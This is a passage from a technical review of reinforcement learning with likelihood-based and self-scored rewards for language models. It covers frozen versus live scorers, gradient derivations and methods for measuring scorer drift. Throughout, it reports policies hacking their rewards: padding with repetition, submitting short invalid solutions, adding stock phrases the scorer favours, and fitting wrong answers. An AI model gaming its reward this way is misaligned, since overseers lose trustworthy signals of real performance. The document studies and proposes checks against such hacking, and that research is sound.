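| None (starting policy) | −1.50 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | −5.91 | 2.16 | 152 |
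| Checks and likelihood bonus | −0.68 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Checks and bonus within a fixed range | −1.42 | 4.01 | 550 |

This reward scores the response rather than a reference answer, so it has the same weakness as the text-quality metrics mentioned earlier. The policy exploited it by repeating itself, which reduced the share of distinct two-token sequences from 0.713 to 0.177. The result can't show that the reference-answer rewards that Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared would fail the same way.

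The bonus also did not cause the whole fall in quality, since the constraint checks alone had already cut it to 2.16. The bonus changed the kind of bad response, from very short and improbable to long and repetitive. At the average log-likelihoods in the table, it is worth only about 0.022 at the start and 0.051 at the end, against 1 for meeting every constraint. But when all samples in a group meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus. A reward difference of about 0.03 was thus enough to change the policy's output substantially, which supports the earlier concern about small lifts in Ranard's data.

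The last row shows a remedy. Yoon and colleagues had the starting policy answer each request with and without the constraints, and used the likelihoods of these two answers as a lower and an upper limit. A response whose likelihood falls between the limits earns a fixed bonus, and one above the upper limit earns nothing. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51.

For rewards that do score a reference answer, the closest evidence is that VR-CLI's original reward produced repetitive reasoning. Its scorer was also frozen, so changes to the scorer's weights cannot explain the repetition.

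### Frozen scorers that held

A critic is a network that estimates, from a problem and the response so far, the chance that the final answer will be correct. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on about 560,000 graded responses, froze it, and used it as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy solving mathematics problems. They corrected its score for a bias against long responses, then gave a reward of 1 if the corrected score was above a threshold of about 0.52 and 0 if it was below. They set both the correction and the threshold once, using 512 responses from the starting policy.

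Three runs lasted 310 to 378 steps without collapsing. Li and colleagues used each run's own responses to measure how often the critic scored a correct response above an incorrect one, and found no significant trend over 310 steps in any healthy run. However, the best threshold moved between 0.33 and 0.64. The share of responses that earned a reward exceeded the share that were correct by at most one percentage point at the start, and by about five points by step 300. The critic had not changed, but the policy had moved towards responses that the critic scored highly, and more wrong answers now earned a reward. *NOVER* gives this kind of divergence as its reason for updating the scorer, though the divergence measured here was fairly mild.

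Whether a frozen scorer holds up can depend on the reward formula, and here the threshold was essential. When Li and colleagues rewarded the corrected score directly, with the same frozen critic, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a run trained on true labels, then fell to 16.2%, below the starting policy's 21.2%. With a threshold, a response that has already passed gains nothing from a higher score, whereas a continuous score keeps rewarding any feature that raises it, including length. Most likelihood rewards are continuous in this sense. VR-CLI's is partly protected because it stops rising at a 2% improvement, but a hack that produced that improvement would still earn the full reward.

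Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using a frozen judge of about 26 billion parameters, built by their own company. The judge outputs the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 responses from four other models, adjusting its outputs to match observed frequencies. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards.

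The same judge did worse on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. Its average reward there was 0.28 while the true accuracy was 0.17, so it was overconfident. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout that run, which suggests that the harder questions caused the error and that the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. A gap between reward and true accuracy is therefore not proof of hacking, though a gap that grows during training is much more suspicious.

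How reassuring these runs are depends on how much searching the policy did. Multiplying the responses per step by the number of steps gives a rough measure:

| Frozen scorer | Responses written | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned verifier, Huang and colleagues | 3.7 million | Reward split from GPT-4o's grades |
| xVerify-3B, Huang and colleagues | 4.5 million | Gap to GPT-4o's grades stayed within 0.004 |
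| Critic with threshold, Li and colleagues | 0.32–0.39 million | Ranking held, threshold became too lenient |
| Same critic, continuous score | 0.26 million | Accuracy rose, then fell below its start |
| Calibrated judge, Agnihotri and Kapoor | 0.026 million | Gap to true accuracy stayed nearly constant |

The calibrated judge scored only as many responses as Huang and colleagues' policy wrote in about three iterations. Agnihotri and Kapoor also ran each reward with a single random seed, and their judge was far larger than the policy it trained. xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives a direct verdict without writing out reasoning, was used in training the longest without being hacked. It had also resisted the attack patterns, and is the best evidence here that a frozen scorer can hold up under prolonged optimisation.

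### Running a pilot against the frozen scorer

Given these results, researchers should briefly train the policy against a frozen scorer before asking whether self-scoring is safe. During that run, they should log a measure of correctness that does not affect the reward. Ranard's controls cannot replace this run because they involve no trained policy.

A check on the starting policy's own samples can come first, at almost no cost. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, developed it for robots trained on frozen visual rewards. If training maximises the reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the optimal policy is

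$$\pi^*(z)\propto\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

For small changes, a type of output with initial share $p_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$ therefore ends up with a share of about

$$p_k\left(1+\frac{\bar r_k-\bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over all outputs. A bad output can spread without outscoring good ones, provided it outscores the average. Suppose 20% of a policy's reasoning texts are sound derivations with a lift of 0.20, 30% are generic remarks with a lift of 0.10, and 50% are muddled and have no lift. The average is 0.07, so training at first increases both the derivations and the generic remarks. Luo and colleagues found that their version of the check predicted the outcome in all nine studies where they applied it. It can only assess kinds of text that the starting policy already writes, though, and an exploit that emerges late in training may not be among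 them.

The pilot itself needs four things.

1. Use a snapshot of the starting policy as the scorer, with the reward formula, template and group size of the planned run. At the first step, this gives the same rewards as self-scoring would.
2. Record the correctness of every sample with zero weight in the reward, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did. Where a rule can check answers, let the policy finish its answer after the reasoning text and compare it with the reference. For long prose, have people or an unrelated model rate a fixed number of samples at each checkpoint.
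3. Test each checkpoint on held-out questions as well, at the answer length intended for use.
4. Save the reasoning texts and their lengths, and read the ones with the highest rewards.

The third item matters because checking correctness on the training questions can miss a failure. In Li and colleagues' continuous run, accuracy on training batches rose from 43.0% at the start to 49.6% at step 250, while held-out accuracy was collapsing. The average score also stayed close to the true success rate. The saved texts would have revealed the problem, because responses restated their answer 68 times on average, up from about twice.

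Reading samples can also reveal failures that the success rate doesn't show. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of failing by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Similarly, a policy that writes reasoning text could solve more problems while also writing more empty filler that happens to score well.

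Unlike a calibrated probability, a log-probability can't be meaningfully subtracted from an accuracy, because the two have different units. The tester can plot both over time and look for the point where correctness stalls while the reward keeps rising. It also helps to compute, within each question, how often reasoning that led to a correct answer scored above reasoning that led to a wrong one. If that figure falls, the reward is getting worse at separating good samples from bad.

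It is hard to say how long the pilot should last. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent trained against an imprecise reward model started to exploit it after only 20 steps by submitting short, invalid solutions. A 100-step pilot would have caught that but missed all three splits that Huang and colleagues observed. A short pilot mainly rules out quick failures. Continuing the frozen-scorer run alongside the self-scored one, with the same questions and settings, gives a comparison at every later step.

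If the run with the frozen scorer fails, the reward needs to be fixed before self-scoring is worth testing. Harder search alone doesn't explain the difference if the frozen run holds up but the self-scored run fails after a similar number of samples, and repeated runs with other random seeds give the same result. In that case, the likely causes are the scorer's changing weights and, in methods such as JEPO, the supervised term, which a frozen scorer lacks.

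## What changes when the policy computes its own reward

In a self-scored run, the same weights write the reasoning text and compute its score. An update can therefore raise the reward by increasing the score a given text receives, as well as by making high-scoring texts more frequent.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights. For one question, training on the self-scored log-probability reward maximises

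$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid p)\,\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z).$$

The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two sums. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, both become averages over texts that the policy samples:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid p)}_{\text{reinforcement term}}+\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z)}_{\text{supervised term}}\Bigr].$$

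The reinforcement term shifts probability towards reasoning texts with higher scores. The supervised term is ordinary fine-tuning. It takes the text as given and trains the weights to predict the reference answer after it. With a frozen scorer $\phi$, the score doesn't depend on $\theta$, and only the reinforcement term remains:

$$\nabla J_{\text{frozen}}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\log \pi_\phi(a^*\mid p,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid p)\bigr].$$

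Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on $z$, such as the average score of other samples, leaves the expected reinforcement term unchanged. The supervised term doesn't compare samples, so Zhou and colleagues subtract the group average only in the reinforcement term. Once every sample in a group opens with the same useless phrase, comparing the samples no longer reinforces that phrase, but the supervised term still trains the weights to give the reference answer after it.

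When a reward is defined as lift over a live control, differentiating the control's score adds a third term to the gradient, $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,c)$, which makes the reference answer less probable without reasoning. The policy could then increase its lift by getting worse at answering directly. The loss that Kwiatkowski and colleagues use avoids this by treating the subtracted quantity as a constant.

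VeriFree weights the supervised term by $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z)$, while single-sample JEPO always gives it a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reasoning text that concludes 7 apples remain when the reference answer is 6. JEPO still trains the policy to answer 6 after this text. They suspect this encourages reasoning that doesn't match the answer.

For a one-token answer with probability $q$, the supervised push on that token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is $1-q$ under JEPO and $q(1-q)$ under VeriFree. If 6 has a probability of 0.01 after the faulty text, the push is 0.99 under JEPO and about 0.01 under VeriFree. JEPO therefore trains hardest on texts that point away from the answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems, VeriFree scored 84.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark and JEPO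 scored 83.0%. On Minerva Math, they scored 42.7% and 39.0%. The two methods also use different rewards in the reinforcement term, so we cannot tell from these results how much the weighting matters.

### Blocking the supervised term does not freeze the scorer

A method can drop the supervised term by treating the score as a constant, as *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) does. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and the reward depends on how probable the true token becomes. *RLP* blocks the gradient through this score and updates the model only through the tokens of the thought. But the same network writes the thought and scores the token, so every update also changes the scorer.

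A first-order approximation shows by how much. Suppose an update with learning rate $\eta$ reinforces samples $z_i$ according to their advantages $A_i$. The score $\ell_\theta(z')$ of any fixed text $z'$ then changes by about

$$\Delta \ell(z')\approx\eta\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid p)\cdot\nabla\ell_\theta(z').$$

The change is zero only if the dot products are all zero or cancel out. Nothing ensures this, because a transformer uses the same layers to continue a derivation and to state its result. For example, reinforcing texts that end with "so 6 apples remain" will probably make 6 a more likely answer after other texts about the same apples.

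In RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues subtract a baseline from the reward: the token's log-probability without any thought. The baseline is computed by a lagged copy of the model, which moves a thousandth of the way towards the current weights after each step. They describe the lag partly as a protection against reward hacking, but every thought in a group has the same baseline, so it cancels when they subtract the group's mean reward. The lag changes the reported reward but cannot affect which thoughts an update reinforces. RLP still uses the current weights to score the answer after the reasoning text, and these are the weights a tester should check to find out whether a method's scorer is live.

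### The case for self-scoring

The best argument for a live scorer is that the score has a concrete meaning. Suppose the policy writes reasoning text $z$ and then samples an answer $a$, and only the exact string $a^*$ counts as correct. Its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p,z)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}\bigr]=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z).$$

The right-hand side is VeriFree's reward, so any rise in it is a real rise in the policy's chance of giving the reference answer to that question. In the earlier example, an uninformative sentence raised the probability of a three-token answer from 0.0063 to 0.0315. If a different model does the scoring, the policy may get the reward without answering any better. When the policy scores itself, the sentence raises the share of samples with the exact answer from 0.6% to about 3.2%, even though it still teaches a human reader nothing.

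The identity holds only if the policy answers with the same weights and template that produced the score. It must also sample at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, as Zhou and colleagues do in training. The scored string should include the marker that ends the answer, because otherwise its probability also counts longer answers that begin with the reference.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that using the probability of the reference answer as the reward gives a gradient estimate with no more variance than sampling an answer and checking it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for about 3,000 steps, during which it wrote roughly 380,000 responses. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, against 65.9% for a policy trained with a separate verifier. Accuracy and the average probability of the reference answer correlated at 0.82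 during training. The correlation is weaker evidence than the accuracy itself, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

The argument is weaker for log-probability rewards. For a single reasoning text, a higher log-probability still means a higher chance of success. Averaged over many texts and questions, however, the two can come apart, because the logarithm gives great weight to improvements among very improbable answers. Raising a probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the log-probability, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.6. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the effect with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems:

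| Training reward | Success when sampling | Success with most likely tokens | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 11.0% | 14.0% | −2.57 |
| Correctness of a sampled answer | 38.6% | 38.3% | −3.55 |
| Raw probability | 36.8% | 38.7% | −2.73 |
| Log-probability | 25.8% | 37.9% | −0.59 |

The log-probability reward produced by far the highest likelihood, but when outputs were sampled, its success was only about two-thirds that of the correctness reward. That gap almost disappeared when the policy always picked its most likely next token. In the run rewarded for correctness, average log-probability fell by almost 1 while success more than tripled. Testers therefore can't treat a change in average log-probability as a change in success, even when the policy scores itself.

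*NOVER* answers the charge that a self-scoring model acts as "both athlete and referee" by arguing that the scorer passes no judgement of its own, because the reference answer comes from the data. This is a good defence against one kind of cheating, since the policy can't change which answer earns the reward. But the credit each reasoning text gets for that answer still depends on the scorer's weights. The exact-match identity also doesn't strictly apply to *NOVER*, because its lagged scorer measures how likely an older version of the policy would be to answer correctly. Some of *NOVER*'s own ablation runs showed hacking even though the answer was fixed.

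### What happens without a reference answer

Some self-rewards use no reference answer. Self-certainty rewards a response for the policy's confidence in its predictions, and majority vote rewards each sample whose answer matches the most common one in its group. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on several models and subjects. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority vote helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed to a single output after about 500 steps.

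He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why majority vote behaves this way. Let $m$ be the share of samples that give the majority answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. A single update can raise this share to at most

$$m'=\frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta}+1-m}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the majority answer's share can grow from 40% to 64% in one update and to 83% in the next. The formula is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. In the experiments, the majority-vote reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The experiments varied four settings across five reference-free rewards. Almost every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Training sets of 128 problems or fewer were an exception and remained stable for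 the full 600 steps of that test.

If the reward instead goes to samples that match the reference answer, the same formula applies, with $m$ as the probability of that answer. Each update then reinforces the correct answer, whatever the policy initially preferred. Zhou and colleagues trained policies of similar size for 3,000 to 4,000 steps and still obtained large gains. The data and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the fixed answer probably prevented this kind of collapse.

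### What exact-match success leaves unprotected

A policy can get better at reproducing the training answers without learning anything that helps with new questions. Rahman and colleagues observed this with rewards for correct final answers. Under the identity, these rewards are equivalent on average to VeriFree's when only one string is correct. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on eight mathematics problems. It came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, and by then had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500. A mathematics-specialised Qwen model took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. They also replaced the reference answers of up to 90% of the training questions with common wrong answers. Llama's training reward rose almost as it had with the correct answers, so the model could fit wrong answers nearly as easily as right ones.

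A correct answer also doesn't guarantee meaningful reasoning. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in correct responses supported the final answer. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning was judged to support the answer much less often than Qwen's. The supervised term could make this problem worse, because it trains the policy to give the right answer even after irrelevant text. In an extreme case, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that reasoning shrank to a few tokens on long-answer tasks while the likelihood of the reference answer rose.

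Correct answers worded differently from the reference create another gap between reward and accuracy. In one training example that Zhou and colleagues print, the policy answers "Cepheid variables", which is right but doesn't match the reference string, "cepheid variable stars". Suppose a policy answers 1.6 half the time and the equivalent 8/5 another 30% of the time. If the reference is 8/5 and training changes these shares to 10% and 70%, the reward more than doubles while the policy is still right 80% of the time. A phrase that only changes the answer's format could produce this shift. The problem seems small for short mathematical answers, since Zhou and colleagues gained only slightly from adding equivalent answers to the training data. It is probably much larger for proofs and prose, which allow far more wordings.

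Finally, the scorer changes as the policy trains, so the same text can score −1.2 at step 100 and −0.9 at step 1,000. A rising reward curve therefore combines changes in what the policy writes with changes in how it scores a given text.

### When a clean frozen test carries over

Under a limit on how far the scorer has moved, a frozen-scorer test does say something about later rewards. None of the papers discussed here states the following condition, which is a new derivation from the definition of lift. Let $\ell_0$ be the average log-probability of the reference answer under the tested snapshot, and $\ell_t$ the same quantity under the live scorer at step $t$. For a prefix $s$ and control $c$, the lift at step $t$ is

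$$\text{lift}_t(s)=\text{lift}_0(s)+\bigl[\ell_t(s)-\ell_0(s)\bigr]-\bigl[\ell_t(c)-\ell_0(c)\bigr].$$

Suppose that no tested prefix had a lift above $e$ under the snapshot, and that neither bracket exceeds $d$ in size. The worst case is that the score after the prefix rises by $d$ while the score after the control falls by $d$. So

$$\text{lift}_t(s)\le e+2d.$$

With $e=0.02$ and $d=0.05$, the later lift is at most 0.12 per token. This bound is still more than three times the 0.035 that high reasoning effort added in Ranard's data. To limit the lift to 0.035 with the same $e$, $d$ could be at most 0.0075.

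The condition covers only the prefixes and questions tested, and a prefix the search missed may have had a large lift from the start. The same arithmetic works for other reward formulas, including the clipped score, if $e$ and $d$ are both defined for that formula.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a related bound on how much a learned bonus added to the reward can change. The bonus depends on embeddings of the prompt and response, and the bound grows as those embeddings move. Embeddings from a frozen model don't move, so the bound is zero. In the paper's experiment, switching to embeddings from the policy being trained reduced the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares models' responses, from 90.8% to 87.1%.

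In a likelihood-reward run, $d$ is probably larger than 0.05. The log-probability reward in the table above raised the average log-probability by about 2. Some of that gain came from better reasoning text, so it doesn't measure how much the scorer changed. But $d$ would exceed 0.05 if scores for the same text changed by more than about a fortieth of that gain.

### Why a KL penalty does not supply the limit

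Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. It might seem to limit $d$ as well. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over text sampled from the current policy of the log-ratio between its probabilities and those of the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid p)}{\pi_0(y\mid p)}\right].$$

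A small average divergence still allows large changes in the log-probabilities of rare tokens. Suppose the probability of the reference answer's next token rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and all other tokens shrink in proportion. The divergence at that position is only 0.014, but the token's log-probability rises by 2.3, which is 46 times a $d$ of 0.05.

The penalty also compares the two policies on different text from $d$. It uses what the current policy writes, whereas $d$ uses the reference answer after a tested prefix. The policy may never write that prefix, and it rarely samples a long reference answer word for word. The penalty only discourages change, and a large enough reward will outweigh it. Its strength varies widely between methods. Zhou and colleagues use no KL penalty, Kwiatkowski and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.001 on mathematics and none in their main long-answer runs, and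 *NOVER* uses 0.1. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues increased the coefficient on long answers, the final log-probability of the reference answer was lower.

*EDIT* (2026) measures the divergence directly in a model that grades written answers. It uses a frozen copy of the model to read off the expected mark after each reasoning step, because the trained policy could otherwise reduce its penalty by shifting that reading instead of grading better. On 200 test responses, the trained policy's readings had an average KL divergence of 0.026 from the frozen copy's. This is good evidence that the two usually agree, but it is an average over many readings, and the example above shows that an even smaller divergence can occur alongside a large change in one log-probability.

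### Drift that cancels and drift that does not

The condition $e+2d$ is often stricter than it needs to be, because much of the scorer's movement may affect all texts alike. If the scorer learns the usual format of the reference answers, for instance, it may raise the score of every sample for a question by a similar amount. Subtracting the group's mean removes this shared shift, just as it removes the control. Suppose the score of sample $i$ at step $t$ is

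$$\ell_t(z_i)=\ell_0(z_i)+u_t+w_t(z_i),$$

where $u_t$ is the same for all samples of the question and $w_t(z_i)$ depends on the text. The advantage before any division by the standard deviation is then

$$A_i=\bigl[\ell_0(z_i)+w_t(z_i)\bigr]-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bigl[\ell_0(z_j)+w_t(z_j)\bigr],$$

with $G$ the number of samples. The shared shift $u_t$ has dropped out, so in the reinforcement term only text-dependent drift can change which samples gain.

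For example, four samples might score −1.20, −1.10, −1.00 and −0.90 under the snapshot. If the live scorer adds 0.50 to each, the advantages remain −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. If it adds a further 0.12 to the two lowest-scoring samples because they contain a stock phrase that it now scores higher, the advantages become −0.09, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.09. Training then raises the probability of the second sample and lowers that of the third, although neither text has changed.

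The transfer condition can use this distinction. If the shifts after the prefix and after the control differ by at most $\delta$, the later lift is at most $e+\delta$, however large the shared shift. For example, if every relevant score has risen by between 0.49 and 0.51, $\delta$ is at most 0.02, so a prefix with a tested lift of 0.02 can have a later lift of at most 0.04. Using only the largest absolute change, $d=0.51$, would give a useless limit of 1.04.

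The reward formula affects how well the cancellation works. *NOVER* proves that dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes a positive scale factor that all samples share. This matters for raw probabilities, where adding the same amount to every log-probability multiplies every reward by the same factor. VeriFree skips the division, so a shared rise in log-probability leaves the order of the samples unchanged but makes the updates larger. Clipping and thresholds can break the cancellation altogether, because a shared shift may push some samples past the limit but not others.

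The supervised term has no such protection, since it doesn't compare samples. It can also produce text-dependent drift, because it trains the scorer on the policy's own reasoning. A phrase the policy writes in most of its samples gets far more of this training than a control string it never writes. The reference answer's probability could therefore rise more after the phrase than after the control, even if the phrase had no lift under the original snapshot.

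## Measuring scorer drift and co-adaptation by re-scoring saved text

A tester can separate improvements in the reasoning text from scorer drift by saving the text from a self-scored run and re-scoring it with weights from other checkpoints. Re-scoring generates no new text, so it takes little enough compute to repeat throughout a run.

### Filling a two-by-two table

The procedure needs text and weights from two points in the run.

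1. Before training, choose a few hundred questions with reference answers. Take some from the training set and some from source documents that the run will never use.
2. Have the starting policy write several reasoning texts for each question. Save their tokens and the starting weights. These are the old text and the old scorer.
3. At a later checkpoint, have the policy write about the same questions, with the same template and sampling settings. These texts and the checkpoint's weights are the new text and the new scorer.
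4. Compute the reward for every text under both sets of weights. Use the same software throughout, since different programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.
5. Average over the texts for each question, then over the questions. Keep the figures for individual questions, and treat questions from one source document as a single unit when computing standard errors.

With the average log-probability per token as the reward, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

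| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| New text | −1.7 | −0.5 |

The reward curve includes only two of these four numbers, the −2.0 at the start and the −0.5 at the later checkpoint, so it shows a rise of 1.5.

### Splitting the rise into three parts

Let $m_{ab}$ be the entry for text $a$ and scorer $b$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. Then

$$m_{11}-m_{00}=\underbrace{(m_{10}-m_{00})}_{\text{better text}}+\underbrace{(m_{01}-m_{00})}_{\text{drift on old text}}+\underbrace{(m_{11}-m_{10}-m_{01}+m_{00})}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

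Statisticians routinely split the results of two-factor experiments this way and call the last part the interaction. None of the papers discussed here applies the split to a likelihood reward.

In the example, the new text scores 0.3 higher than the old text under the old scorer. Switching to the new scorer adds 0.8 to the old text, which is the drift, and 1.2 to the new text. The difference between these two gains is the remainder of 0.4, which measures co-adaptation. With a frozen scorer, the two columns would be identical, so the drift and the remainder would both be zero.

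The size of the remainder depends on the reward formula. Converting the four entries to probabilities gives 0.135, 0.301, 0.183 and 0.607, in row order. The remainder is then 0.258 out of a total rise of 0.471, or 55%, compared with 27% in log-probabilities. If the last entry were −0.9, the remainder would be zero in log-probabilities but 0.058 in probabilities, so a small positive remainder can come from the choice of scale alone. Close to the maximum log-probability of zero, the scale instead makes the remainder smaller, because there is little room left for text and scorer to add to each other's gains.

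### What each part can show

The first part, better text, is the easiest to interpret because the weights used to measure it were never trained on the new text. It can still come from text that exploits the old scorer, as in a run with a frozen scorer. It can also come from the reasoning getting shorter, if the starting policy's reasoning was making the answer less probable.

Scores on old text may drift because the policy has learned more about the subject. A policy that has learned more chemistry will give the correct answer more often, even after a mediocre explanation that it wrote before training. The policy may also have learned only the usual format of the answers, or memorised the answers to the training questions. In all three cases the reward curve overstates how much the reasoning text has improved, but none of them involves writing text that hacks the reward.

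A positive remainder is just as ambiguous. If the new text applies a theorem that only the new scorer can use, the old scorer would give the text little credit and the new scorer would give it a lot. But the same numbers would appear if the policy had started opening every text with a stock phrase, and the scorer had learned to assign a higher likelihood to reference answers after that phrase. A remainder near zero doesn't rule out this co-adaptation either, because positive and negative values on different questions can cancel.

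The averages also don't show whether the drift favoured some texts over others, and only drift of that kind distorts the group comparison. To check for it, the tester can rank the old texts for each question under both scorers and compare the rankings.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, ran a similar check on a model that generates images and scores how well they match the prompt. Before training, they built a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts, then re-scored them at every checkpoint. At first, the model ranked the good image above the bad one 81.2% of the time. When the scorer shared weights with the generator, this fell to 63.0%, although no gradient flowed through the score. With a frozen scorer, it stayed at 81.2%.

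The change in the scorer explains only part of the harm in that experiment. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, fell by 9.4 points with shared weights and by 7.6 points with the frozen scorer. Sharing weights does not damage every reward, since a different self-score, based on how well the model removes noise from its own images, caused almost no loss on GenEval in either setup.

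### Re-scoring fixed trajectories in practice

The closest language-model precedent is *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its agents learn from a teacher, a copy of the same model that also sees how each attempt turned out. To test whether the teacher's corrections affected the next policy, the researchers computed the probabilities of the same actions from each round under the weights from before and after the update. They looked at actions to which the teacher assigned lower probability than the policy did.

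| Environment | Rounds compared | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 1 and 2 | −0.384 |
| ALFWorld | 2 and 3 | −0.063 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 1 and 2 | −0.696 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 and 6 | +0.006 |

A fall of 0.696 halves a probability, and this one happened after a single round of training on 200 tasks. Training directly lowers the probability of these actions, so other text probably changes less. Most of the change came early, which is a reason to re-score the first few checkpoints as well as the last.

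These figures correspond to the drift on old text. They cannot show co-adaptation, because measuring it also requires scoring the new text with the old weights. Zhou, Wu and colleagues scored the policy's own actions, not a reference answer.

### Adding a row without reasoning

The table becomes much more informative with a third row, in which the reference answer directly follows the question. Suppose this row gave the following scores (also invented):

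| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning text | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Old text | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| New text | −1.7 | −0.5 |

The score without any reasoning has risen by 1.4, almost as much as the reward, while the gain from adding the policy's current text has grown only from 0.1 to 0.2. So the policy has mostly learned to predict the answer directly. The old text now lowers the score by 0.5 compared with no text, perhaps because text of that kind is now unlikely under the new scorer. This drop explains much of the 0.4 remainder, so the remainder is weak evidence that the new text has become more useful.

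The tester should report the no-reasoning scores as well as the lift, because the lift also grows when the policy gets worse at answering directly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also compared two inputs under the same weights, to monitor policies trained on lists of grading criteria. At each checkpoint, they let the policy see the criteria while writing, then measured how much less probable the same responses became without the criteria. In each of four runs, this gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from an outside panel of judges, and it was narrowest within 100 training steps of that reward's peak. The timing is stronger evidence than the correlation. A policy's own probabilities can therefore help with monitoring, although this measure involves no reference answer.

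### Scoring the text with an unrelated model

A third scorer from another model family can help interpret the remainder. If the new text also scores higher than the old text under this model, which was not used in training, the gain can't depend entirely on patterns that score well only under the policy's own weights.

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, ran this check on a self-scored log-probability reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and hid the question when scoring the answer, so the reasoning text had to contain everything needed to reach it. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%. Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 then scored the reference answers after Llama's reasoning, and their scores rose together with Llama's own over three training runs. GPT-2 is a useful test because it is probably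 too weak to decipher a sophisticated hidden code.

This is good evidence that the text became more informative, but a joint rise doesn't show that all of Llama's gain carried over. Some of the rise may also come from restating the question more fully, which would help any scorer that isn't given the question. The check also doesn't rule out priming. The sentence that promises to state only the final figure is uninformative, but it would probably raise the right answer's probability under many unrelated models.

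If the third scorer shows no gain, it may be too weak to follow the new reasoning. A tester should include at least one scorer that solves these problems better than the trained policy. A snapshot of the starting policy is a poor substitute. In Chen and Pan's experiment, the frozen scorer's correlation with a panel of three outside image scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. The old-scorer column may become less reliable in the same way late in a run.

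The third scorer's training data also matters. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one model writes questions and answers from source documents and another learns to solve them. The questioner's reward depends on how often the solver agrees with its answers. After three rounds, the share of cases in which both gave the same wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

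A separate solver for the reward did not help when it had learned from the same documents, and shared errors stayed at 6.4% and 8.7%. Shared errors fell to 3.0% and 3.7% with solvers trained only on other documents. Reference answers taken from the data prevent this particular loop because the policy cannot write its own errors into them. But a third scorer fine-tuned on the same questions could still share the policy's memorised answers or learned formats.

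### Damaging the reasoning text

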